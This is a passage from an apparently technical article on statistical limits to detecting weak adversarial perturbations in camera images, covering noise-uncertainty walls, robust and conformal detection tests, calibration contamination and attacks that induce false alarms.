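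To measure ρ, Porr and Muñoz Bohollo also slide a two-second window along a recording and note the highest and lowest noise power. They describe ρ as the ratio of these two variances, but their equations require the square root of that ratio. The wall is low for a person lying still, because the noise stays similar throughout the recording. Clenching the jaw raises the wall by adding bursts of muscle noise.

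Their method has two weaknesses for someone checking a camera. It treats a signal as detectable whenever the SNR exceeds the wall, however small the margin. In the worked example, the attack's SNR exceeds the wall at 1% uncertainty by only 0.0002. The method can also overestimate the wall, because estimates of noise power vary even when the noise does not. With 100 clean frames from a perfectly steady camera, the highest and lowest estimates of the standard deviation would typically differ by about 0.9%, which suggests a wall of 0.018 where there is none.

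### Lowering the wall

One remedy is to measure the noise at nearly the same time as the image. A radio receiver can briefly switch from its antenna to a resistor, because most of its noise comes from its own amplifier. A camera can take a frame without light, or read pixels at the edge of the sensor that a mask keeps dark.

If the reference noise has the same level as the noise in the image, the detector can divide the image's energy by the reference's energy, which cancels the unknown level. The reference's energy also fluctuates, so the test loses some power. With a reference of 150,528 values, the shift falls from 11 to 7.8, which is still ample. With 10,000 values, it falls to 2.7.

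The remaining wall depends on how much the noise level can differ between the reference and the image. For a camera, this difference may be large. Dark frames contain no shot noise, which can dominate in bright scenes, so a builder who relies on them has to calculate the shot noise separately, and any error in that calculation reintroduces the wall.

Knowing the pattern helps more, because uncertainty about the noise level then creates no wall. The known-pattern test calculates a sum that averages zero for a clean image at any noise level, and the level affects only how widely the sum varies. If a builder allows for noise of 5.1 grey levels instead of 5, the shift falls from 78 to 76.

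Partial knowledge of the pattern can be enough. Suppose the builder knows only that the attacker changes all four values in each 2 by 2 block by the same amount, either plus 1 or minus 1. Half the sum of the four values has the same noise as a single value, but the attack changes it by 2 grey levels. The differences within the block, suitably scaled, give three more numbers with the same noise, which the attack does not change. The detector divides the average square of the half-sums by the average square of the differences. This ratio is close to 1 for a clean image and close to 1.16 for an attacked one with noise of 5 grey levels. The shift is about 19, so the test outperforms the plain energy test, and its threshold can be set without estimating the noise level.

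This method works only if neighbouring noise values are independent. If values in the same block have a correlation of 0.04, the ratio for clean images rises to about 1.17, slightly more than the attack would produce. A builder who cannot rule out a correlation of that size still cannot tell whether a raised ratio comes from the attack or from correlated noise.

Bollig, Disch and colleagues (2016) prove in *SNR-Walls in Eigenvalue-based Spectrum Sensing* that a well-known radio detector makes the same exchange. It compares the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of its measurements. As measurements accumulate, independent noise of equal strength makes all the eigenvalues approach the same value, whatever its power, while a correlated signal raises the largest. Engineers had regarded this detector as an exception to the SNR wall. The paper shows that it has a wall too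 when the amount of correlation in the noise is uncertain, derives a lower bound on the wall, and supports the result with simulations.

### Attacks that resemble extra noise

An attacker who chooses signs at random leaves no smooth pattern for the detector to use. The attacker can also make the attack statistically identical to the effect of a noisier sensor, so even a more sophisticated test than the energy test could not tell the two apart.

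Suppose the attacker draws each change from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 grey level, and the camera's noise is an independent Gaussian with a standard deviation of 4.95. Their sum is also Gaussian, with a variance of 24.5025 + 1 = 25.5025, which is 5.05 squared. The attacked images therefore have the same distribution as clean images from a camera with a noise level of 5.05. If the builder cannot rule out either camera, the wall applies to every test, not just the energy test. Any test, including a neural network, has a total error of at least 1 in the worst case, and more images from the same camera don't help.

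(As with the coin-tossing attacker, this error is an average over random draws, and at least one fixed pattern does as well against any given test.)

An attacker who adds plus or minus 1 at random leaves a trace, because the resulting distribution is slightly flatter than a Gaussian. The kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations divided by the square of their variance, is 3 for a Gaussian and about 2.997 for the attacked values. The estimate of the kurtosis from a single image has a standard deviation of about 0.013, so the shift is only 0.23 standard deviations. Detecting the attack with 99% power at 1% false alarms would take about 400 attacked images. The kurtosis of the original noise would also have to match the Gaussian value to three decimal places, which camera makers do not guarantee.

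Carpentier and Verzelen (2017) work out in *Adaptive estimation of the sparsity in the Gaussian vector model* how the detection limit depends on the number of values the attacker changes. They assume independent Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is the same everywhere and unknown, but within a known range. They ask how long a perturbation of at most k values must be for some test to keep the worst-case total error below a chosen level.

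Leaving out constant factors, and measuring in units of the noise variance, the required squared length is k·log(1 + √n/k) when k is at most √n. This holds whether or not the builder knows the noise level. When k is larger than √n, the required squared length is √n if the builder knows the level and √(k√n) otherwise. For the image in the worked example, √n is 388, and the formulas give these lengths in noise standard deviations:

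| Values changed | Level known | Level unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 13 |
| 388 | 16 | 16 |
| 1,505 (1%) | 20 | 28 |
| 15,053 (10%) | 20 | 49 |

Sparse attacks are no harder to detect when the builder doesn't know the noise level, because they leave nearly all the values unchanged and the builder can estimate the noise level from the image itself. An attack that changes many values distorts that estimate, so the builder has to look for changes in the shape of the distribution instead.

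A rough calculation with fourth powers explains the formula for dense attacks. If k values each move by *a* noise standard deviations, and k is a small share of n, the sum of fourth powers rises by about k*a*⁴ more than a higher noise level would produce. The noise makes that sum fluctuate by an amount proportional to √n. The attack therefore becomes detectable when *a*⁴ is about √n/k. Its squared length, k*a*², is then about √(k√n), as in Carpentier and Verzelen's result.

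The formula holds only when the attacker changes no more than some fixed share of the values. Above that share, the required length is greater. An attacker who changes every value can make the perturbation look like Gaussian noise, and the required length then grows in proportion to √n. For a 1% uncertainty in the noise standard deviation, the required length is √n, here 388, times the square root of the wall, or about 77. This is just below the length of the attack in the worked example, which is 78.

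### When the shape of the noise is unknown

So far the noise has been Gaussian, with only its level or correlation uncertain. A builder may instead know only that the true distribution is close to the assumed one.

Let P₀ and P₁ be the assumed distributions of clean and perturbed measurements, and let TV be the total variation distance between them. The true distributions, Q₀ and Q₁, can be any distributions within total variation distance η of P₀ and P₁, respectively. The true probability of any event then differs from the one the builder calculated by at most η.

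Take a test that flags measurements in a region R. Its false-alarm rate is at most P₀(R) + η and its power is at least P₁(R) − η, so its total error is at most

1 − [P₁(R) − P₀(R)] + 2η.

The best choice of R makes the bracket equal to TV, which guarantees a total error of no more than 1 − TV + 2η. If this is above 1, the builder does better to guess blindly, with a total error of exactly 1. The builder can therefore always guarantee a total error of

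1 − max(0, TV − 2η).

No test can guarantee a lower total error. Suppose the true distributions are the mixtures Q₀ = (1 − t)P₀ + tP₁ and Q₁ = (1 − t)P₁ + tP₀. Each is t·TV from the distribution the builder assumed, so t can be as large as η/TV. Since Q₁ − Q₀ = (1 − 2t)(P₁ − P₀), the distance between the true distributions is (1 − 2t)·TV, which equals TV − 2η at the largest allowed t. By the overlap bound, any test on them then has a total error of at least 1 − TV + 2η. When t reaches one half, the two mixtures are identical, so a larger η cannot make detection any harder.

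For one score shifted by 0.2 standard deviations, TV is 0.0797. If η is 0.04, then 2η is 0.08 and no guaranteed power remains.

A small error in the zero level can produce this result. Suppose the builder believes that the noise averages zero, but the true average could be half a grey level higher or lower. A shift of that size is a tenth of a standard deviation, and it puts the true distribution at a TV distance of 0.0399 from the assumed one. If a camera reads half a level too low and an attack adds 1 grey level, its readings have the same distribution as those of an unattacked camera that reads half a level too high.

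More observations do not restore the detector's power. If one value has the same distribution with and without an attack, so does any collection of such independent values. When η is 0.04, 150,528 values give no more power than one, whereas about 540 are enough to detect the attack if the builder knows the noise exactly.

Uncertainty about the noise does far less harm when η is below half of TV, because more data can compensate for it. Above half of TV, no amount of data is enough. Suppose η is 0.02, and the detector counts how many values lie above 0.1 standard deviations. A clean value does so with a probability of at most 0.480, and a perturbed value with a probability of at least 0.520. Counting over about 3,400 independent values brings both error rates down to 1%, which is roughly six times as much data as the detector would need if the noise distribution were known.

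Xu, Bello and Honorio (2020), in *A Le Cam Type Bound for Adversarial Learning and Applications*, use the same kind of neighbourhood to study learning from tampered data. Their bound adds a term for the tampering, which they remark is at most twice the TV distance allowed to the adversary. This holds only for a single observation, because small departures accumulate over many. An offset of a tenth of a standard deviation gives a TV distance of 0.04 for one value and about 0.75 for 540 values jointly. This accumulation is also why pooling fails in the camera example, where the possible error in the noise model grows as fast as the evidence of an attack.

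These figures assume that the builder knows which way the attacker moves each value. If the attacker instead chooses each sign at random with equal probability, the TV distance between a clean and a perturbed value is only about 0.01, so an η of about 0.005 removes all guaranteed power. A 1% error in the noise standard deviation changes the distribution of a single value by a TV distance that is also about 0.005. The SNR wall therefore follows from this calculation too, which doesn't assume an energy test.

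### Noise that varies together

A builder may know the noise level exactly but little else about the noise. Marteau and Sapatinas (2018), in *Minimax signal detection under weak noise assumptions*, assume that each noise value has mean zero, a known variance and a fourth moment below a fixed limit. They do not require the noise to be Gaussian or its values to be independent. A test's false alarm rate must stay below α for every noise distribution that meets these conditions, and its miss rate must stay below β for every such distribution and every signal above a given length.

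They study signals whose components shrink at a given rate, as those of smooth curves do. Their test subtracts the known noise variance from each squared measurement and adds up the results. With n equally noisy components, the detectable squared length is proportional to √n for independent Gaussian noise and to n under their weaker conditions. The detectable length therefore scales as n^(1/4) in the first case and n^(1/2) in the second. For the image in the worked example, these scales are about 20 and about 388 noise standard deviations.

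The higher scale is familiar from estimation. Reconstructing an unknown pattern from one noisy image produces an error of about one noise standard deviation at each value, and these errors have a combined length of about √n. Detection is normally much easier than estimation because it can use the whole image to answer a single yes-or-no question. Marteau and Sapatinas call it surprising that this advantage disappears.

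Their lower bound includes a constant, so it can be calculated. With false alarms at 1%, no test can guarantee a miss rate below 1% unless the perturbation is longer than about 244 noise standard deviations, or 3.1 grey levels per value when the change is spread evenly. This assumes that the possible attacks include patterns of that length.

A simple example of such noise is a single random offset, with a standard deviation of 5 grey levels, that the sensor adds to every value in an image. Each value on its own behaves exactly as in the worked example, but all 150,528 together provide only one independent measurement of the noise. If an attacker brightens the whole image by 3 grey levels, the change is hard to distinguish from an ordinary offset.

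A milder and more realistic form of dependence still makes the attack much harder to detect. If the noise values in each image are independent but their standard deviation varies by about 1% from image to image, perhaps with temperature, the energy of a clean image has a standard deviation of about 3,060 instead of 549. The attack still raises the energy by 6,021, but this is now a shift of about 2 standard deviations instead of 11, so the power at a 1% false alarm rate drops from nearly 100% to 36%.

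Heavy tails weaken the energy test much less if the noise values are independent and the builder knows their variance. A kurtosis of 6, twice that of a Gaussian, makes the squares of the values vary more, which reduces the shift from 11 to about 7. So when independence is in doubt, a builder with limited time for measurement will usually learn more by checking whether the noise values vary together than by modelling their tails.

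The variance of the sum of squares combines the variances of the individual squares with the covariances between them. The limit on fourth moments keeps the first part proportional to n, but the covariances, which are zero for independent noise, can add up to an amount proportional to n². Marteau and Sapatinas recover the usual detection scale for several standard problems by placing an additional condition on the noise.

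A threshold that has to work for every permitted distribution must also be higher. For a 1% false-alarm rate, Marteau and Sapatinas set the threshold ten standard deviations above the test statistic's clean average. If the statistic were known to follow a bell curve, 2.33 standard deviations would be enough.

### What a worst-case limit leaves open

These results concern guarantees over a class of noise distributions, and attacks may be much easier to detect in a particular camera's noise than in the worst noise in the class. For example, when the noise level is uncertain by 1%, the energy test's threshold is set for the noisiest possible camera, at 5.05 grey levels. With that threshold, the test catches about 1% of attacks if the true level is 4.95, but more than 99% if it is 5.00. The test can therefore guarantee a detection rate of only about 1%, even though a builder whose estimate of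 5.00 happened to be right would never notice a problem.

The worst noise must also resemble the attack. An unknown offset of half a grey level, shared by every value, completely hides a uniform brightening of 1 grey level, but it has no effect on the detection of a known pattern that raises half the values and lowers the other half. If an attacker chooses a pattern without knowing the sensor, an error in the noise model will usually be unrelated to that pattern. An attacker who has studied the sensor can make the attack harder to detect by matching the pattern to whatever the builder is least sure of about the noise.

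Scales such as n^(1/4) and n^(1/2) describe how a limit grows with the size of the image, but they seldom determine whether a particular attack can be detected. The attack in the worked example has a length of 78, which lies between n^(1/4) ≈ 20 and n^(1/2) ≈ 388, so whether a detector can catch it depends on the constants and on the camera.

A builder who can attach probabilities to the possible noise levels, not just a range, can often claim much better detection. Suppose the noise standard deviation varies between cameras of one model by about 0.5%, following a bell curve. A threshold set for 1% false alarms across all the cameras then catches about 92% of attacks, whereas a threshold based on a strict range of plus or minus 1% guarantees almost no detection. But the 92% is an average over cameras, and an attacker who targets only a camera known to be 1% quieter than the rest gets past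 the same threshold nearly nine times in ten.

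## Choosing a score and setting the threshold from clean data

Errors in a noise model carry over to any threshold calculated from it. A builder who doubts the model can choose a score that moderate errors in the model barely affect, then set the threshold by computing that score on clean images. This method needs no noise model, but it takes many images and works only while new images resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

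### Clipping the likelihood ratio

The likelihood-ratio test multiplies the ratios p₁(x)/p₀(x) for all the values it examines. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, pointed out that a single ratio near zero or infinity can dominate the product. He proposed limiting each ratio to a fixed range before multiplying.

If the builder in the worked example knows the attacker's pattern, testing a patch of 540 values gives 99% power at a 1% false-alarm rate. In Gaussian noise, the test adds up the deviations, each multiplied by the sign of the pattern at that value. A faulty pixel that reads 255 where the scene is black is 51 noise standard deviations too high. If the pattern is positive there, this one value raises the sum by 2.2 of the sum's standard deviations, and the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to about 45%. Clipping every deviation at about 1.2 noise standard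 deviations keeps the rate at 1.2%. The clipped test still has 98.5% power when no pixel is faulty.

The right clipping points depend on how many bad values the builder expects. Suppose a share ε of the values may come from any distribution whatever. According to the survey by Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021), *Minimax Robust Detection*, the hardest pair of distributions to tell apart then has the densities

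q₀ = max{c₀p₁, (1 − ε)p₀} and q₁ = max{c₁p₀, (1 − ε)p₁},

where the constants c₀ and c₁ make each density integrate to 1. In this worst case, the bad values in a clean image fall where they look most like an attack, and those in an attacked image fall where they look most innocent. The ratio q₁/q₀ is the clipped version of p₁/p₀, so Huber's test is the likelihood-ratio test for the worst case. For a shift of 0.2 and ε = 1%, the equations put the clipping points about 1.2 standard deviations either side of the midpoint between the clean and perturbed means. Guaranteeing 99% power and 1% false alarms then takes about 840 values instead of 540.

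Clipping limits the influence of each bad value, but many bad values can still hide an attack. The two worst-case distributions become identical when ε reaches TV/(1 + TV), which is 7.4% for a shift of 0.2. Beyond that point, no test can guarantee anything. Fauß and colleagues give an example with two distributions that differ more, for which the limit is about 28%. If errors are measured in total variation distance instead, the limit is TV/2, as calculated earlier.

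They also warn that allowing for too much uncertainty produces a detector that works poorly under ordinary conditions. The contamination model can allow for too much, because it includes extreme outliers that a good sensor may never produce, or too little, because it assumes that all other values follow the nominal distribution exactly. For a sensor whose values all depart slightly from that distribution, a builder can instead set upper and lower limits on the density at each point and calculate the worst case within that band by repeated rescaling. *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives clipped likelihood ratios for neighbourhoods defined by total variation distance, whose sizes may differ for clean and perturbed inputs. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests* (2024) extends Huber's idea to data that arrive one observation at a time.

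### Measuring distance to the pattern

Huber's test requires a density for the noise. Shevlyakov, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Minimum Distance Neyman-Pearson Detection of a Weak Signal in Non-Gaussian Noise*, ask for less. Their detector compares how far the data lie from zero with how far they lie from the known pattern s, and flags the input when

Σρ(xᵢ) − Σρ(xᵢ − sᵢ) > λ,

where ρ measures distance and λ is the threshold. They assume that the noise values are independent, with the same symmetric, single-peaked density. They also assume that the pattern is weak at each value, with a limited total energy E.

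Let ψ be the derivative of ρ. With many values, the power at false-alarm rate α is

1 − Φ(z_α − √(E/V)), where V = E[ψ²]/(E[ψ′])²

and the square brackets denote averages over the noise. The shift is therefore √(E/V), and a good choice of ρ makes V small for every noise density that the builder considers possible. The best ρ depends on what the builder knows:

- If the noise variance has a known upper limit, the best choice is squared distance, which gives the ordinary known-pattern sum. The guarantee is useless when the limit has to be very high, as it does for noise with extreme outliers.
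- If the density at zero has a known lower limit, the best choice is absolute distance.
- If the noise is Gaussian apart from a known share of contamination, the best choice is Huber's distance, which is quadratic near zero and linear further out.

In a test with 10% of the noise drawn from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite, the squared-distance detector caught only 1% of perturbations at a 1% false-alarm rate. The detectors based on absolute distance and Huber's distance remained effective, and Huber's distance also did better than absolute distance in plain Gaussian noise.

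For 10% contamination, Shevlyakov and colleagues guarantee 0.819 times the shift available in uncontaminated Gaussian noise, or about 64 in the worked example. This is consistent with the 7.4% limit because they assume that the noise is symmetric about zero and has the same distribution with and without an attack. Under these assumptions, bad values can obscure the shift caused by an attack but cannot produce a similar one. A zero error of half a grey level breaks the symmetry, so the guarantee no longer applies.

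They also state a lower limit on the usable false-alarm rate and say that the power tends to 1 above it. But by their formula, the power is constant when the energy is fixed, and staying above the limit only ensures that the power exceeds one half. A builder can set the rate below this limit and accept more misses.

### Estimating the perturbation while testing for it

A builder who doesn't know the perturbation's pattern can estimate it from the image under test. The generalized likelihood ratio test (GLRT) finds the perturbation that best fits the data under each hypothesis, then compares how well the hypotheses fit.

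Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani (2022), in *Generalized Likelihood Ratio Test for Adversarially Robust Hypothesis Testing*, use the GLRT to classify a noisy signal that an attacker may have changed by up to ε per value. They assume that the builder knows each class's density and ε. When the noise is Gaussian, independent and equally strong in every value, the test subtracts each class's mean from the data, moves every difference towards zero by ε (stopping at zero), and sums the squares. It then chooses the class with the smallest sum.

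Puranik and colleagues compare the GLRT with a classifier designed for the worst attack. That classifier ignores values where a full-strength attack could erase the difference between the two classes, while the GLRT uses all the values. In simulations, the GLRT was competitive against full-strength attacks and balanced accuracy and robustness better against weaker ones. They also show that if the class means are μ and −μ, the ordinary nearest-mean rule, which has no defence, errs at least half the time once ε exceeds the sum of the squares of μ's entries divided by the sum of their absolute values. This limit is 1 grey level if every entry of μ is 1, but 10 if a hundredth of the entries are 10 and the rest are zero.

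This classifier is designed to give the right answer despite an attack, but the same method can also produce a detector. The detector compares a perturbation of zero, for a clean image, with one of any size up to ε per value, for an attacked image. A deviation of x noise standard deviations adds x² to the score if |x| is below ε, and 2ε|x| − ε² otherwise. With ε = 0.2, about 84% of clean deviations are larger than ε and the rest add at most 0.04 each, so the score behaves much like a sum of absolute deviations. Without a limit on the perturbation, the estimated perturbation would match every deviation exactly and the GLRT would become the energy test.

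The GLRT estimates 150,528 unknown changes from 150,528 values, which does not improve detection here. Its shift is about 10.3, slightly below the energy test's 11.0. Its advantage is that it gives large deviations less weight. For several scores, the table gives the shift in the worked example with Gaussian noise and the largest shift that one faulty value, 255 grey levels too high, can cause.

| Score | Pattern known? | Shift from the attack | Shift from one faulty value |
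|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of deviations | yes | 78 | 0.13 |
| Sum of deviations, clipped at 1.2 | yes | 75 | below 0.01 |
| Absolute distance | yes | 62 | below 0.01 |
| Energy test | no | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| Energy test, squares capped at 9 | no | 10.9 | 0.02 |
| GLRT with a limit of 1 grey level | no | 10.3 | 0.2 |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, one faulty value out of 150,528 sets off the plain energy test about 99% of the time. Capping each squared deviation at 9 prevents this with almost no loss of detection power. However, the cap hides attacks concentrated on a few values. Detecting those still requires the separate test on the largest deviation, which cannot distinguish an attacked pixel from a faulty one.

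None of the scores for unknown patterns removes the SNR wall, because a noisier sensor raises absolute deviations as well as squared ones. Fauß and colleagues recommend adaptive methods such as the GLRT when the builder can estimate the unknown parameters reliably, and worst-case methods when whole distributions are uncertain. They add that guarantees for adaptive methods often hold only as the amount of data grows without limit, which is a good reason to set the threshold from clean images.

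### Ranking a new score among clean ones

Suppose the builder has a calibration set of m clean images that played no part in designing the score. The detector calculates their scores S₁ to S_m and compares them with the score S of a new image. If higher scores are more suspicious, the conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above S)/(m + 1).

The detector flags the image when p is at most α. For example, with 999 calibration images and α = 0.001, it flags an image only if its score exceeds all 999.

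This procedure needs no formula for the noise, but it assumes that the m + 1 images are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. If the new image is clean, its score is then equally likely to have any of the m + 1 ranks. The probability that a clean image gets a p-value at or below α is therefore at most α, whatever the shape of the distribution, and ties can only lower it.

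With m calibration images, the smallest false-alarm rate α the detector can use is 1/(m + 1). If α is set lower, the detector never flags anything. A rate of 1% needs at least 99 calibration images, and 0.1% needs at least 999.

*ConfHit* (2026), which applies conformal methods to generative design, also requires the score to be trained independently of the calibration data. A network trained on the calibration images would usually score them as less suspicious than new clean images, so the threshold would be too low.

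The guarantee covers false alarms but not misses. For example, a score that ignores the image and returns a random number satisfies the guarantee, but it flags attacked images only as often as clean ones. More calibration data also cannot make a weak attack detectable.

The false-alarm guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) distinguish this from a guarantee for the particular set the builder has. If the 999 clean scores happen to be low, the threshold is too low for as long as the builder uses them. With independent images, the true false-alarm rate is above 0.2%, twice the target, for about 14% of calibration sets of this size. With 9,999 images and the same target, only about 0.5% of sets give a rate above 0.2%.

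Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values so that, with a chosen probability, they are valid for the particular calibration set. In the simplest case, the threshold is the highest of m calibration scores. The true false-alarm rate then exceeds 0.1% only if all m scores fall in the lower 99.9% of the distribution, which has probability 0.999^m. For 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.1%, the builder needs about 3,000 images instead of 999.

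### A camera at 30 frames a second

At 30 frames a second, a camera produces 108,000 frames an hour, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.001 gives 108 false alarms an hour.

Reducing this to one false alarm a day requires a rate of 1 in 2,592,000 frames, which takes about 2.6 million calibration frames, or a full day of clean video. The threshold would then be that day's highest score. Even if the frames were independent, there would be a 5% chance that this threshold would allow more than three false alarms a day. Frames are seldom independent, because neighbouring ones resemble each other.

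A builder with less video could fit a curve to the calibration scores and extend it into the tail, but the threshold would again depend on an assumption about extreme values. As a compromise, the builder could use ranks for moderate false-alarm rates, where the calibration set contains many examples, and treat any rate below 1/(m + 1) as an extrapolation.

### When the noise drifts

Exchangeability fails when the camera warms up, the light fades or the scenes change. Low false-alarm rates suffer most.

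Suppose clean scores follow a Gaussian centred on zero, and an increase in noise raises their standard deviation by 10%. A threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate was 2.33 standard deviations from zero and is now 2.11, so the rate rises to 1.7%. A threshold set for one false alarm in a million was 4.75 standard deviations from zero and is now 4.32, so the rate rises to about eight in a million. The camera tuned to one false alarm a day would produce about nine a day.

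This calculation applies to the known-pattern sum, whose average on clean data stays at zero when the noise grows. For the energy test, the same 10% growth in noise raises the average energy by 21%, or about 58 standard deviations, so the detector flags every frame.

When alarms come only once a day, drift shows up much sooner in the p-values of ordinary frames. If nothing has changed, about 10% of frames should have a p-value of 0.1 or less. If the spread of a Gaussian score grows by 10%, that share rises to 12.2%, or about 13,200 frames an hour instead of 10,800. A builder who notices such a change can collect new calibration images, which is how Yun and colleagues restored their detector's false-alarm rate after altering clean images. The builder first has to confirm that the new images are clean, because a sustained weak attack could shift the p-values in the same way.

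### When attacks are rare

Even a well-calibrated detector can produce alarms that are nearly all false. Let π be the share of frames that carry an attack. The share of alarms that are real is

π(1 − β)/[π(1 − β) + (1 − π)α].

Suppose one frame in 100,000 carries an attack, and the detector has a power of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.001. Among 10 million frames, it would catch 90 of the 100 attacked frames and flag about 10,000 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. At 30 frames per second, a camera operator would see about one real alarm and 108 false ones an hour, and would probably stop checking them.

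Increasing the detector's power would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. Even if it caught all 100 attacked frames, that share would rise only from 0.89% to 0.99%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.0001 without losing power would raise the share to 8.3%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 9 in a million, which requires at least 111,000 calibration frames.

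A builder who examines recorded frames in batches can control the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, called the false discovery rate (FDR). The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values of N frames from lowest to highest and finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kq/N, where q is the target rate. It then flags the k frames with the lowest p-values. Conformal p-values from the same calibration set depend on each other, but Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still controls the FDR on average over calibration sets.

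The procedure still requires clean data. To flag a single attacked frame in an hour of video (108,000 frames) with a target of 10%, it needs a p-value of at most 0.1/108,000, which takes more than a million calibration frames.

### When the calibration data may contain attacks

Someone building a detector may have only an archive that could already have been tampered with. Any attacked images in it raise the threshold, which makes later attacks harder to detect.

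Suppose the calibration set has 9,999 images and the target false-alarm rate is 0.001, so the detector flags a new image only if its score ranks among the top 10 of all 10,000. Suppose also that attacked images always score higher than clean ones. The detector then catches every attack if the calibration set is clean. But if 100 of the calibration images carry the same kind of attack, a new attacked image is equally likely to hold any of the top 101 ranks, so the detector catches it only about 10% of the time.

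*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds the same tendency in experiments. Contamination usually makes conformal detectors too conservative, which reduces their power, and does not usually raise the false-alarm rate.

Deleting every suspicious calibration image can set the threshold too low. If a builder removes the top 1% of scores from a clean set, a detector with a target rate of 0.1% will flag 1.1% of clean images. The 2025 paper instead uses the detector to pick out suspects, has people label a limited number of them (50, for example) and removes only the confirmed outliers. This works for outliers that a person can recognize. Nobody can see a change of 1 grey level per value, so a builder would have to confirm such attacks in another way, perhaps by comparing the file with an original copy.

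Another approach is to estimate the clean distribution from the mixed data with methods that are robust to outliers. Roquain and Verzelen (2019), in *False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution*, work out how much contamination this approach can tolerate. In their setting, most of the n independent observations follow a Gaussian with unknown mean and standard deviation, and up to k may each follow any distribution. The aim is to control the FDR while finding at least as many of the k as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would if it used the true Gaussian.

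As n grows, this is possible if k is much smaller than n/log n, but no method can do it if k is much larger. In the first case, the builder can estimate the mean by the median, and the standard deviation by the median distance from that median divided by 0.674. If 5% of the observations lie far out on both sides, this overestimates the standard deviation by about 6%. The usual formula would overestimate it by a factor of about 2.4 if those observations were ten standard deviations from the mean.

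The logarithm comes from the same effect that makes drift so damaging at low false-alarm rates. The tail of a Gaussian beyond t standard deviations shrinks roughly as exp(−t²/2), so a small relative error u in the standard deviation multiplies the tail probability by about exp(ut²). When n is large, t² at the threshold may have to be as large as about 2 log n. Contamination can make u proportional to k/n, so the multiplier stays close to 1 only if k(log n)/n is small.

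If only the mean is unknown, an error of u in it multiplies the tail probability at t by about exp(ut), and the boundary rises to n/√(log n). Heavier tails make this task easier. Laplace noise has tails that shrink only as exp(−t), and when its centre is unknown, it is enough that k/n tends to zero.

For a day of video, n is about 2.6 million and n/log n is about 175,000, or 7% of the frames. The theorem leaves out constant factors, so this is only a rough guide, but Roquain and Verzelen advise caution when contamination is around 10%. They also prove that any method that controls the FDR when contamination is above the boundary must have less power than the ideal procedure for some data below it.

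These are worst-case results, and an actual archive may be easier to handle. To check, Roquain and Verzelen calculate a region of clean distributions consistent with the data, given an upper limit on k. If the procedure flags nearly the same observations for every distribution in the region, the builder can trust the result. If it flags nothing for some of them, the builder should probably flag nothing.

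### Attacks that create false alarms

An attacker may also want the detector to raise false alarms, for example so that its operators stop trusting it. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Conformal Novelty Detection* (Zhang, Pournaderi and colleagues, 2025) tests two conformal methods against attackers who alter normal records until the detector flags them. It does not test whether attackers can hide real outliers.

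One of the methods, AdaDetect, learns its score by separating known normal records from a mixture of calibration and test records. The main experiments used 4,000 normal records to train the score and 1,000 for calibration. The test set had another 1,000 records, including 100 real outliers, and the target FDR was 10%. The practical attacker saw only the test records and which of them the detector flagged. The attacker trained a substitute model on those decisions, chose unflagged records close to the boundary and searched for the smallest change that would make the substitute flag each one. The search used either HopSkipJump or Boundary Attack, both published algorithms.

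The table gives the average FDR over 20 repetitions on four real datasets. The attacks on 10 records used Boundary Attack.

| Data | No attack | 10 records changed | 200 changed, HopSkipJump | 200 changed, Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card transactions | 8% | 10% | 56% | 64% |
| Space shuttle radiators | 1% | 9% | 66% | 70% |
| Network connections | 4% | 9% | 45% | 67% |
| Mammograms | 4% | 7% | 45% | 57% |

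The FDR stayed at or below its target with 10 changed records but rose to between 45% and 70% with 200. For comparison, a detector that flagged exactly the 200 changed records and the 100 real outliers would have had an FDR of 67%. The detector still caught real outliers, often more than before, because the attacker unknowingly pushed some of them over the boundary too.

Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the FDR for an attacker who knows all the true labels. The guarantee still holds for the normal records that the attacker leaves alone, because they remain exchangeable with the calibration data, while the altered records do not. In a simple Gaussian setting with 100 outliers among 1,000 test records, the bound guarantees an FDR of at most 10% only if the attacker changes a single record.

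If the goal is to detect any perturbation, flagging these altered records is correct, but Zhang and colleagues count the flags as errors because the records were normal before the attack. Their attackers also had no fixed limit on the size of the changes, so the results provide little evidence about perturbations weaker than the noise.

The second method, from Bates and colleagues, was run on a test set of 2,000 records, 200 of them altered. On card transactions, HopSkipJump raised the FDR from 8% to 45% with the ordinary p-values and from 9% to 45% with p-values adjusted for the particular calibration set. The adjustment protects against an unlucky choice of clean calibration data, which did not cause these false alarms.

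## Allowing for an attacker who sees the noise first

An outsider's pattern adds its own energy to the noise's, but an insider can prevent this by choosing the sign of each change. In the worked example, the total energy stays the same if the insider moves a random 56% of the values by 1 grey level against the sign of their noise and the other 44% by 1 grey level with it.

A different test might still catch this change. The largest change that can escape every test depends on what the attacker is allowed to add.

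### Reflecting the noise

Mendelson and colleagues take the clean data X to be n independent Gaussian values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. As before, the insider adds r times a vector t from an allowed set T. The detectability radius r(T) is the largest r at which every test either raises false alarms more than 10% of the time or misses the best such attack more than 10% of the time.

In the simplest case, the attacker can add any vector of length at least r. One such vector is −2X, when it is long enough, which turns X into −X. The Gaussian distribution is symmetric, so −X has the same distribution as X, and every test has a total error of 1. The change has length 2‖X‖. For large n, ‖X‖ is close to √n, so the attacker can hide changes of length up to about 2√n.

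A simple test catches much longer perturbations by flagging every input whose length exceeds r/2. If the clean data are shorter than r/2, adding a perturbation of length r or more gives a result longer than r/2. The attacker therefore avoids detection only when the clean data would have caused a false alarm, so the miss rate cannot exceed the false-alarm rate.

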